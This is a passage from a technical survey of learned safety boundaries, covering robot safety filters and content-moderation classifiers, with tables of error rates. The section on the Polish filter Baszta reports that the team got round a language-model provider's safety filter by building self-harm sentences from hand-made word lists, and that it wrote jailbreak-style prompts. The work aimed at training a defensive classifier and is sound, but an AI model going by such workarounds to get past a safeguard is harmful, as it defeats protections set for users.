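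Other researchers acknowledge the same problem. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that a system may switch to its safe controller at different moments in use than it did during calibration. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), on adaptive cruise control, notes that using a calibration result to change the filter also changes the journeys that follow, so fresh calibration or another bound is then needed. Mootz and colleagues prove a bound for hazards among random actions and leave the planner's own proposals to future work. Their bound also applies to each hazard separately, so if a planner proposes five hazards in one run, the chance of accepting at least one could be about 10%.

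One remedy is to limit how much the policy changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the safety margin at each update in proportion to the size of the change. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe. If a new policy is never more than β times as likely as the old one to take any given action, its rate of unsafe actions is at most β times the old rate. For example, if 0.5% of the old policy's actions are unsafe, β can be as high as 4 without the new rate exceeding 2%. Prinster and colleagues use calibration data from the safe policy to find how large β can be. They warn against estimating the risk of many policies and deploying the least conservative one that looks safe, because this favours policies whose risk the data understate by chance.

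Conditions can also drift for reasons unrelated to the filter. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use a method that keeps adjusting the error level as outcomes arrive. Mootz and colleagues point out that this bounds a long-run average, so errors can still cluster just after conditions change. The method also needs frequent feedback. At every step, a robot can compare its prediction with what happened, but if one input in 1,000 is unsafe and the filter misses 2% of those, a developer will see on average one miss per 50,000 inputs.

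Thresholds calibrated on safe examples can become unreliable when the safe inputs change. When Xu and colleagues gave their robots a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, most versions of the detector became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped. Xu and colleagues add that many of those runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

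New kinds of failure are harder to handle. In another simulation, Feldman's drone could crash into obstacles on either side of a room, and the researchers used 25 crashes to calibrate the warning system to a 5% miss rate. The miss rate stayed near 5% whichever side was more common in use, as long as at least a quarter of the calibration flights had started on each side, but when they had all started on one side, it rose steeply as flights from the other side became more common. If a new kind of failure makes up 30% of unsafe inputs and the filter catches none of it, a 5% miss rate becomes 33.5%, and calibrating on more examples of the old kinds would barely lower it.

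## Do robots' learned safety boundaries admit unsafe states?

Robots learn two kinds of boundary. A *failure detector* watches a task and raises an alarm when the task seems to be going wrong. A *safety function* gives every state of the robot a number, which is positive if the robot can still avoid failure and negative if it can't. The boundary is where this number crosses zero. Higher numbers mean safer states, the reverse of an airport scanner's scores.

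FAIL-Detect, which Xu and colleagues trained only on successful runs, can miss many failures. A detector also has to raise its alarm while the robot can still prevent the failure. For example, if a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. With a wall x metres ahead, its safety value is x − v²/10, the gap that remains after the hardest possible braking. At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the value is −10, so the car can no longer avoid a crash even though it hasn't touched anything yet.

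Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call such states "doomed". Their example is a robot arm that yanks up an open bag of sweets. Anyone can label a photo of sweets on the table as a failure, but the spill became unavoidable some time earlier, when the photo still looked fine. The boundary therefore lies some way from the labelled failures, and the learner has to work backwards to it:

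V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

Here ℓ(s) measures how far the state s itself is from failure, and V(s) is the *reachability value*, the closest the robot will come to failure if it always acts as safely as possible. Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier as ℓ and use a world model to predict the next state.

A *control barrier function* B marks off a region that the robot can stay inside forever, though not always the largest such region. In every state it must leave the robot at least one action for which

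(rate of change of B) + γ(B) ≥ 0

where γ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. With γ(B) = B, the value may fall by up to 2 per second when B is 2, by 0.1 per second when B is 0.1, and not at all at the boundary. A safety filter built on B makes the smallest change to the planned action that satisfies this condition.

### Why missing failures do particular harm

Random errors on unfamiliar inputs can push a classifier in either direction, but they bias a reachability value toward "safe" because its formula takes the maximum over actions. Suppose an unsafe state offers ten actions, each leading to a state with a true value of −1, where values below 0 mean unsafe. The training data didn't include these actions, so the network's ten estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.54, and the network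 classifies the state as safe 82% of the time. If the training data had included the actions and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. The formula also carries the error back to earlier states. In this example, a controller that picks the action with the highest estimate picks the one whose safety is most overestimated.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two failure regions. Given actions that lead into that region, the model wrongly predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot elsewhere.

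They also tested a situation close to that of a developer with few examples of failure. They trained a standard latent filter on 1,000 expert drives that never entered the unsafe states around an obstacle and 50 random drives, some of which may have. The filter confidently classified unsafe states as safe. Nakamura and colleagues had trained the same kind of filter on 2,000 drives with random actions, using a very similar car and obstacle, and it came close to the exact solution, with an F1 of 0.984. The two tests differ in other details, but the contrast suggests that the training data's coverage matters more than the filter's design.

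A filter can also steer the robot into states missing from its training data, as happened to Feldman's drone. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes the usual solution: run the filter, label what happens, retrain, and repeat until nothing changes. This can close the gap, but on a real robot some of those runs end in a crash. The methods below therefore try to learn from a fixed set of recordings.

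### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Tabbara and Sibai add a penalty to the training of a barrier function. From each safe state in the data, they sample random actions, predict the next states, and penalise

τ ln Σ exp(B(next state)/τ)

which is a smooth version of the highest value among them. The most optimistic estimate gets the strongest push down. At τ = 0.7, a setting they used, a next state valued at 1 gets 81% of the push and one valued at 0 gets 19%. Nothing labels these states unsafe. Their values only fall relative to the states in the recordings, which other terms of the loss hold in place.

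An earlier method, the in-distribution barrier function, does use labels. It imitates the recorded behaviour, and whenever a sampled action looks too unlikely under the imitation, it labels the resulting state unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai compared the two with a plain neural barrier. In two simulated tasks, a swimming robot and a hopping one, "unsafe" meant going over a speed limit. Their normalised costs convert to these numbers of unsafe time steps per run, averaged over five controllers:

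| Filter | Swimmer | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 15 |
| Plain barrier | 47 | 8 |
| Barrier with the penalty | 12 | 6 |
| Unlikely actions labelled unsafe | 102 | 45 |
| All sampled actions labelled unsafe | 138 | 20 |

The penalty reduced average reward by only about 6% for the swimmer and 3% for the hopper. Surprisingly, the robots sped more with either version of the filter in the last two rows than with no filter, even though these versions labelled more states unsafe and should have been more conservative.

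This probably happens because the sampled states lie right next to recorded safe ones, so the network gets opposite labels for nearly identical inputs. Tabbara and Sibai report that a poor choice of cut-off could give the barrier B the same value everywhere. The filter uses the slope of B to determine which direction is safer, but when B is nearly flat and noisy, its slope can point in any direction. Adding more "unsafe" labels made this error in the barrier's shape worse.

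On a navigation task with camera images, the penalty again did best. With two controllers that imitate the recordings, collision rates averaged 29% without a filter, 11% with the plain barrier and zero with the penalty. With a simple controller that heads straight for the goal, collisions still occurred in 4% of runs with the penalised barrier and 80% with the label-based one. Each combination had only 50 runs. For the swimmer and hopper, Tabbara and Sibai picked the best settings for each method before reporting averages, so a developer who can't test on the real task should expect somewhat worse results.

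### Learning only from recorded actions

Another way to avoid optimistic guesses about unseen actions is not to evaluate them. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) drops the maximum over all actions and uses only the next state in the recordings. On its own this is too conservative, because a recoverable state gets a low value if the recorded driver handled it carelessly.

Their correction is an asymmetric loss that weights underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1 − τ (a different τ from the one above). If two equally common recorded outcomes have values −1 and 1, ordinary least squares gives 0, but τ = 0.9 gives 0.8, close to the better outcome. The method thus assumes the robot takes the best recorded action.

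This works if the driver caused the difference between the outcomes. If the cause was luck, such as a patch of ice that was there half the time, a value of 0.8 is far too optimistic. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the best outcomes suits deterministic systems. They use the lopsided loss instead of a plain maximum partly to limit the effect of lucky runs.

On a simulated vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle, they compared several ways of filtering a controller that imitates the recordings:

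| Method | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% |
| Plain barrier | 92.5% |
| Unlikely actions labelled unsafe | 92.9% |
| Barrier with Tabbara and Sibai's penalty | 93.6% |
| Recorded actions only, lopsided loss | 98.3% |
| Same type of value function, trained through a learned model | 94.6% |

The last row supports the explanation for the optimism. When Tayal and colleagues used learned dynamics during training to predict the effects of actions, including unrecorded ones, the share of runs with violations rose from 1.7% to 5.4%. Using the same learned dynamics only after training, to choose actions, did much less harm.

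They also argue that the penalised barrier "substantially" underestimates the true safe region. They report a safe set volume of 90.9% for the penalised barrier and 92.6% for their own, which gives this claim little support. The same column includes a figure for imitation alone, which has no barrier, so the column seems to measure where the robot stayed safe in practice, not how much each barrier accepts.

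### Labelling the moments before a crash

In a recording that ends in a crash, only the crash frame is certainly unsafe. The second or two before it is ambiguous because the robot may or may not still have been able to avoid the crash. A common approach is to label a fixed number of frames before the crash as unsafe. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the last nine time steps unlabelled, and whether they count as safe or unsafe is learned during training.

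For each unlabelled state, a second network selects the safest action it can find. The state is labelled "safe" only if that action leads to a state that the barrier function rates as safe and a separate model classifies as similar to the labelled data. Otherwise, it is labelled "unsafe". Without the similarity test, an unknown state could be labelled "safe" because of the barrier function's own optimistic estimate for another unknown state, and the barrier function would then train on that label.

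They tried this on a wheeled robot moving among pedestrians, over 30 runs:

| Controller | Success | Closest distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' barrier | 93.3% | 0.58 m |
| Plain barrier | 46.7% | 0.61 m |
| Simple repulsion from obstacles | 80.0% | 0.67 m |
| Standard navigation software, older version | 80.0% | 0.70 m |
| Standard navigation software, newer version | 86.7% | 0.68 m |

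The improvement over the plain barrier is large, but the plain barrier also lacked two other changes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the labelling rule. The lead over the newer navigation software is two runs in 30, which could easily be chance. The robot also passed closer to people than any of the alternatives. Yu and colleagues see that as a sign of an accurate boundary, but with so few runs it could equally mean a smaller safety margin. The remaining failures all happened when pedestrians moved in ways the training data didn't include.

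About 25 of the 40 minutes of driving were failed runs that the team produced on purpose, so failures weren't rare here. Doing this is feasible with a robot that moves at 0.22 metres per second, but much less so with a car.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

Seo and colleagues make the filter avoid whatever the world model can't predict. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree, after subtracting the noise that each network expects anyway. If u is this disagreement and ε a threshold, the distance from failure becomes

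min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the latent state and κ a positive constant. A state counts as failed if it looks like a known failure or if u exceeds ε. The reachability calculation then marks as unsafe every state from which the robot can't avoid ending up in one or the other. Conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets ε, so the bound covers false alarms only.

They tested the idea on a simulated car whose training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures:

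| What counts as uncertain | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states refused |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated threshold | 5% | 7% |
| Disagreement, threshold 0.3 higher | 57% | 2% |
| Disagreement, threshold 0.3 lower | 4% | 15% |
| Rare combination of state and action | 13% | 2% |
| Rare state | 44% | 1% |

Checking only whether a predicted state is rare fails badly, because the world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking ones. For example, the car that jumped out of the failure region landed in an ordinary state. The filter is also sensitive to the threshold, and raising it slightly increases the share of unsafe states it misses from one in 20 to more than half.

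This is a favourable test. The drives stopped where the danger began, so "unfamiliar" and "unsafe" meant almost the same thing. The next task was harder. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, and the training data held 3,000 runs, both good and bad:

| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
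| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Successful runs only, uncertainty as failure | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, without subtracting noise | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures, conservative loss | 33% | 4% | 2% |

The filter that learned only from successes did about as well as the one that learned only from known failures. Combining the two sources helped considerably, but about half of the original failures still happened. Seo and colleagues write that a world model can also be wrong about familiar situations, in which case the networks may make the same bad prediction.

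The paper describes its main filter as having the lowest failure rate, but in its table the version that doesn't subtract noise failed slightly less often. That two-point difference over 1,000 starting positions could be chance. A good reason to prefer the main version is the difference in unfinished runs, which is not due to chance.

The last row seems to contradict Tabbara and Sibai, who found that a conservative penalty helped a lot, but the methods differ. Seo and colleagues adapted two existing conservative losses to reachability, and the other one did even worse, with 41% failures. Tabbara and Sibai's penalty does not affect the values of recorded states, and when they removed that feature, average collisions in the camera task rose from 1.3% to 46.7%. Conservative training is evidently sensitive to details unrelated to its intended level of caution.

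### When learned boundaries collapse

A developer who knows a robot's equations of motion and can simulate them can generate plenty of failures, but the learned boundary can still be wrong. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained safety functions in three ways for 15 simulated systems, from a pendulum to a quadrotor. The first method used only the equation that a correct reachability value must satisfy. The other two also used example values, found by searching for a sequence of actions that keeps the system safe. One search sampled from all possible actions, and the other tried only extreme ones, such as full thrust or none.

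The table gives the share of *accepted* states from which the system went on to fail when it followed the policy that the safety function implies:

| System | Equation only | All actions sampled | Extreme actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 100% (four of five runs accepted nothing) | 0% | 0% |
| Vertical drone | 37% | accepted nothing | 0% |
| Cart with a pole | 88% | accepted nothing | 0.2% |
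| Landing rocket | 76% | 56% | 1.2% |
| Four-legged robot's trunk | 100% | accepted nothing | 0.1% |
| Quadrotor | 5.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The equation alone has useless solutions. A constant function has no slope, so it satisfies the equation if the constant is low enough, and a constant below zero classifies every state as unsafe. More dimensions didn't make this failure more likely. It occurred on the pendulum, which has only two, while the result for the six-dimensional double integrator, a point that accelerates freely, was almost perfect.

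Sampling from all actions mostly produced the opposite error, classifying safe states as unsafe. Saving a falling pendulum takes sustained full torque, which a random sampler rarely produces. Because the search found few of these recoveries, it labelled many recoverable states as unsafe, and the trained boundary enclosed only about a third of the true safe region.

A search that doesn't look far enough ahead causes more unsafe states to be accepted. For an underwater vehicle, Derajić shortened the search from 4 seconds to 0.8, less time than the vehicle needs to brake. The share of accepted states that led to failure rose from 1.2% to 3.9%, because the search ended before the collisions occurred.

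These percentages are the share of accepted states that are unsafe, which can differ greatly from the miss rate, the share of unsafe states that are accepted. The best quadrotor boundary accepts about 92% of all states, and 1.1% of those lead to failure, which is about 1% of all states. About nine in ten of the 8% it refuses also lead to failure, so it misses roughly one unsafe state in eight. The rocket boundary from sampled actions accepts so few states that it misses only about 3% of unsafe ones, even though 56% of the states it accepts are unsafe. The 56% is the relevant figure for a robot that plans to stay in the accepted region.

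Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, found that learned boundaries can admit unsafe states less often than hand-built ones. They computed the true safe region numerically for a simulated car on a race track and compared seven methods with it. Three hand-built barriers had false-safe rates of 2.4%, 8.5% and 25.5%, while the four learned functions had rates between 0% and 1.5%. The most conservative, a neural barrier, classified no unsafe state as safe but had a false-unsafe rate of 36.8%.

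The neural barrier is this conservative because it scores each state by what happens when one fixed backup controller takes over, in this case one that steers back to the middle of the track. No fixed controller can do better than the best possible one, so an exact score of this kind is never too high. Refusing a third of safe states matters little if the car doesn't need to visit them, and it didn't noticeably hurt performance here. With this filter the car passed 90 gates per run on average without ever crashing, compared with 80 when the filter used the true safe region.

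An accurate boundary doesn't guarantee safe driving either. With the hand-built barrier that had a false-safe rate of 2.4%, the robot still crashed in 27% of runs. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the smooth approximation they used to turn the barrier into a filter distorted its slopes.

### Searching for failures near the boundary

A developer with a simulator can also choose where to look for failures. Most random states are clearly safe or clearly unrecoverable, so they help little in locating the boundary. For one of their learned functions, Wang and colleagues started more of the training runs near the edge of the track.

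In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) train a network to handle many arrangements of obstacles. They warn that its errors can go either way, so it can mark unsafe states as safe in rare arrangements without anyone noticing. They therefore design the network so that any remaining errors reject safe states rather than accept unsafe ones. They also look for arrangements in which it breaks the reachability condition and train on those, so the region it accepts as safe grows towards the true safe region from inside. On a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, their method led to markedly fewer collisions than the methods they compared it with.

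Simulated runs can also correct the threshold after training. For a more realistic race car, Wang and colleagues simulated a million starting states and raised the acceptance threshold above zero until they could state, with near certainty, that at most 1% of accepted states led to a collision within two seconds. The accepted region then covered between 21% and 51% of the drivable states, depending on the method. Nobody knows what share of the drivable states is truly safe for this car, so it is unclear how many safe states were rejected. The guarantee applies only to the simulated car. If the real tyres grip less, some of the accepted states are unsafe, and more simulated runs will not reveal this.

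### Which way did each method err?

| Method | Training data | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Latent filter that ignores uncertainty | 1,000 safe drives, 50 random ones | Permissive |
| Latent filter that treats uncertainty as failure | Safe drives only | Small errors both ways |
| Same filter, block task | Good and bad runs | Still missed half the failures, and stalled more often |
| Barrier that labels unlikely actions unsafe | Recordings plus sampled states | Permissive in effect |
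| Value based on recorded actions, without correction | Recordings | Conservative |
| Barrier based on one backup controller | Unlimited simulation | Conservative |
| Reachability equation alone | None | Refused everything, or accepted doomed states |
| Reachability with sampled actions | Simulated searches, few rescues | Mostly conservative, but permissive for the rocket |

When failures are rare in the data, a learned safety boundary can become permissive or conservative, depending on the method. A careful human driver seldom approaches the car's limits, so the recordings lack both crashes and narrow escapes. Methods that estimate the outcomes of actions nobody took, then select the action with the best estimate, tend to become permissive because they predict escapes that aren't possible. Methods that use only the recorded actions tend to miss real escapes and become conservative. The clearest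 permissive errors came from methods that estimate untried actions, but a robot needs such a method to outperform the people who recorded its data.

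## Do content moderation classifiers let rare harms through?

Most developers of content filters search for unsafe examples, so harmful text is far more common in their training data than in what people post. This makes their data unlike a careful driver's recordings, which contain almost no crashes.

### How rare is content that breaks the rules?

Platforms sample views to estimate how much harmful content gets past moderation. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube sends a sample of viewed videos to reviewers, who decide which ones break the rules. The Facebook figures in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) describe what was still visible after moderation, so harmful content may make up a larger share of what users posted.

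Researchers have also sampled posts directly. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labelled 240,000 random tweets from one day in September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. *NaijaHate* (2024) did the same for Nigeria. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sampled the text that passed through OpenAI's products. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show training data, including that of a Polish filter described in *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026).

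| Content | Share that is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Facebook views, adult nudity, spring 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook views, violent and graphic content, spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Tweets, hate speech | 0.7% (Kenya 0.2%, India 1.7%) |
| Nigerian tweets, hate speech | 0.16% |
| OpenAI traffic, any category | 3.4% |
| OpenAI traffic, hateful threats | 0.03% |
| English hate speech datasets | 31% |
| Bielik Guard's training data | 45% |

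The main reason for enriching the data is the cost of labelling. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) notes that random sampling represents a platform faithfully but is very inefficient, while selective sampling is cheaper but biased. At a prevalence of 0.7%, finding 1,000 hateful tweets means labelling about 143,000 randomly sampled ones. Only 31 of the 20,000 Kenyan tweets that Tonneau's team labelled were hateful.

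### Does enrichment make filters too strict?

By the prevalence correction described earlier, a content moderation filter should overestimate the chance of harm when harmful examples are more common in its training data than in real use. If 45% of the training examples are harmful but only 2.2% of real prompts are, the filter overstates the log-odds of harm by about 3.6. With a threshold of 50%, it then refuses any prompt whose real chance of harm is above 2.7%.

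Wróbel and colleagues tested several filters on 3,000 unfiltered prompts from Polish chatbot users. These counts follow from their percentages:

| Filter | Prompts flagged | Of those, harmful | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, smaller model | 85 | 66 (78%) | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 (32%) | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 323 | 44 (14%) | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 537 | 42 (8%) | 16.5% |
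| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 581 | 66 (11%) | 17.2% |

Qwen3Guard flagged almost seven times as many prompts as Bielik Guard but found the same number of harmful ones. The comparison is rough because annotators judged each filter by its own policy. Even by those policies, most of the prompts that the last three filters flagged were false positives.

Bielik Guard raised few false alarms even though 45% of its training text was harmful. This is probably because its developers drew the training texts from a pool already selected for dangerous subjects. Many of the safe examples therefore resembled harmful ones, which taught the filter to accept safe text of this kind. The prevalence correction assumes that enrichment changes only the number of safe examples, but here it also changed the kind of safe examples in the training set.

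A training set enriched with unsafe examples can still contain very few examples of a particular harm. Bielik Guard's data includes 311 texts about crime, or 4.5% of the total, and these cover everything from drug production to fraud. A filter can therefore refuse too much overall and still miss a kind of crime that none of its training texts describe.

### Precision when harm is rare

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. If p is the prevalence, d the share of harmful items that the filter catches and f its false alarm rate, then

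precision = p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

Take a filter that catches 90% of harmful posts with a 1% false alarm rate. Among a million posts with a prevalence of 0.1%, it flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful posts and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 8%. The same filter looks very different elsewhere:

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 45% | 99% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 0.7% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.03% | 3% |

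In the best-known result from *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues measured the *average precision* (the area under the precision-recall curve) of publicly available hate speech detectors. It averaged 40% on academic datasets but only 9.4% on their random tweets. Because hateful tweets are rarer in a random sample, average precision would fall even if the detectors ranked hateful and harmless tweets equally well on both, so the drop doesn't show that their boundaries are misplaced.

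In the same study, when the best detector for each language or country flagged the top-scoring 1% of tweets, it missed 60–80% of the hate in most cases, with a false alarm rate just under 1%. Neither rate depends directly on prevalence. Catching more than 80% of the hate required flagging at least 10% of all tweets, which for English would be 5.1 million a day. In Turkish, flagging 10% caught only 40% of the hate. These were public models from 2024 or earlier, so private systems and current models may well do better.

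The missed tweets were disproportionately political in ten of the twelve samples. Political hate was common on Twitter, making up as much as 66% of all hate in German, but academic datasets seldom focus on it. Detection was better where the targets covered by research matched the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data did not correlate significantly with detection. Twelve samples are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits an error in the boundary's shape, caused by missing kinds of harm, better than an error caused by too few examples. Some of the missed tweets were also borderline, since annotators had disagreed about them more often than about other hateful tweets.

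Dialect also affects performance. On the Nigerian tweets, a classifier trained for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, while Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector, had 8.6%. Both were tested on the same tweets, so prevalence can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since the *HateDay* annotators followed guidelines partly based on those used to train the Nigerian classifier.

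### How OpenAI searched for rare harms in 2022

Active learning uses a model to select which examples people label next. OpenAI's 2022 moderation system repeatedly drew a large random sample of production traffic and scored it with the latest model. It then selected some items for labelling at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. Finally, it reweighted the selection to make it more varied.

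In a test, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 production examples in each of three rounds, chosen either actively or at random. About 40% of the actively chosen examples were unsafe, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Active selection improved ranking more than random selection did in every category, and up to ten times more in rare ones.

A separate experiment compared data sources. The developers trained on 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 labelled production examples. The last three columns give average precision on production traffic:

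| Category | Share, random | Share, active | Public | Plus synthetic | Plus production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.5% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.1% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.9% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.3% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Production examples helped far more than synthetic ones, especially for self-harm. Rarity alone didn't determine a category's score. Hateful threats were the rarest category but had one of the highest scores, while graphic violence was eight times as common and had the lowest score in the table.

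Active learning can miss a kind of harm that the current model scores near zero, because only the random part of the selection can find it. Even if all 2,000 examples in a round were random, there would be a 55% chance that none of them contained a harm with a prevalence of 0.03%.

These methods can still save a lot of labelling. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, adapted a similar method that lawyers use to search company documents for evidence. The method reduced the labelling needed to find 80% of the offending posts by 20–55% in tests that included categories as rare as 0.04%. For rare categories, choosing the highest-scoring posts worked about as well as choosing the most uncertain ones, because even the top-scoring posts were uncertain.

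Only about 5% of the training data for OpenAI's 2022 system was non-English. In September 2024 the company introduced a successor based on GPT-4o that also accepts images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes it as more accurate, particularly in languages other than English. The company's moderation service still used this model in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

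OpenAI now uses two stages to detect some harms in its own products, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Small classifiers first pick out any content that might concern a subject such as biology or self-harm. A larger model called Safety Reasoner then checks that content against a written policy. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power.

Suppose the first stage is the filter with 8% precision, and the second stage clears 95% of the harmless posts it receives and 5% of the harmful ones. Precision rises to 63%, while the miss rate rises only from 10% to 14.5%. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its open-weight reasoning models.

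### Shieldstral: 54 million examples, few unsafe images

A filter trained on a very large dataset can still be permissive when it applies unfamiliar rules. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter that answers a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence. Its training data consisted of 45.2 million samples from public text datasets, 4.4 million synthetic text samples and 4.5 million samples with images.

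Unsafe images were hard to find because public collections are fewer, smaller and narrower than those for text, and a language model can't generate new images. To compensate, the developers added mostly ordinary photographs, which serve as safe examples, and about 2,000 ways of wording the questions. These additions make the safe examples more varied but include few new kinds of unsafe image. The model had an average F1 of 83.8% on three image benchmarks, higher than the other filters tested, but an average F1 doesn't show whether the remaining errors are mostly misses or false alarms.

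For text, the developers tested the filter on a separately designed set of harm categories. The false alarm rates below are estimates from their other figures:

| Version | Harmful matches caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 0% |
| Public data | 46% | about 9% |
| Public and synthetic data | 95% | about 50% |
| Final blend of models | 86% | about 13% |

Synthetic data turned a permissive boundary into a very strict one, so much of the gain in the third row came from a change in offset. The score also got better at separating the two groups. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the distance between their means grew from about 1.25 standard deviations with public data to 1.6 with synthetic data and 2.2 in the final blend, which averages the weights of several models. A "false alarm" in this test usually meant confusing one harm with a related one, such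 as kidnapping with physical violence, so the 50% false alarm rate doesn't apply to harmless text.

### Baszta: both errors in one filter

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a small Polish filter trained on 26,248 texts in the same five categories as Bielik Guard. About 4,500 texts were sexual, but only 1,246 concerned self-harm. The team used a language model to write more examples for the smaller categories, in the commanding style of jailbreak prompts. For self-harm, the provider's safety filter blocked about 90% of the requests, so the team built sentences from hand-made lists of verbs, targets and contexts instead. Synthetic texts make up about 41% of the final self-harm category.

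The main test, Gadzi Język, consists of 520 harmful prompts. Without synthetic data, the average F1 over the five categories fell from 0.63 to 0.47. Górski and colleagues also credit the added crime prompts with raising F1 for crime from 0.675 to 0.985. But 505 of the 520 test prompts concern crime, so a filter that labels every prompt as crime would also score 0.985. An earlier version of Baszta, trained before the team added the crime prompts, scored 0.985 too, so the gain is poor evidence that the filter learned to recognise crime.

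When the team chose thresholds using part of Gadzi Język, the filter flagged every safe text as crime, because the calibration data contained no safe texts to show that a low threshold would cause false alarms. Choosing new thresholds on a mix of safe and harmful texts cut the false alarm rate to 5.5%, but average F1 on the harmful prompts fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

Even a 5.5% false positive rate is high for live traffic. With those thresholds, the filter flagged 91% of the Gadzi Język prompts. If both rates stayed the same on traffic with 2.2% harmful prompts, the filter's precision would be about 27%. With 0.1% harmful prompts, it would be under 2%.

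A test called HateCheck-PL shows where the hate category goes wrong. These are some of its weakest results, with ordinary profanity for comparison:

| Type of text | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Hate expressed only through a slur | 30% |
| Implicit or emotive derogation | 37% |
| Hate with spaces inserted to disguise it | 41% |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 48–61% |
| Harmless: neutral or positive mention of a group | 51–57% |
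| Harmless: profanity without hate | 93% |

The filter misses 70% of hate expressed only through slurs and flags almost half of the neutral or positive mentions of a group. Lowering the threshold would catch more slurs but also flag more harmless mentions, so the error is in the shape of the boundary.

Early versions of OpenAI's 2022 model raised the same kind of false alarm, rating the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The developers traced another false alarm, on "all immigrants", to the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing that phrase were harmful. To fix the problem, they put both group names and random objects into the same insulting templates, so that neither the name nor the insult alone signalled hate.

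Rare categories aren't always the hardest to classify. Hate is the most common harm in Bielik Guard's data, but the smaller model had its lowest F1 score on it, 0.63. It scored 0.71 on crime, the rarest category. Wróbel and colleagues think hate is hard because people disagree about it.

Górski and colleagues also found that the ranking of filters can change with prevalence. On PolyGuard-PL, a test set in which 44% of prompts are harmful, HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.82 and Bielik Guard only 0.48. On the 3,000 real prompts, Bielik Guard had much higher precision. HerBERT-PL-Guard's false alarm rate was similar on PolyGuard-PL (7.0%) and the real prompts (4.7%), but its precision works out to about 89% on PolyGuard-PL and was 32% on the real prompts.

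### When reviewers set the threshold

A platform can make a filter permissive without changing anything the filter has learned. Suppose harmless scores follow N(0,1) and harmful scores follow N(3.61,1), which gives the earlier filter with 90% caught and 1% false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, raising the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold chosen so that | Flagged per million posts | Precision | Miss rate |
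|---|---|---|---|
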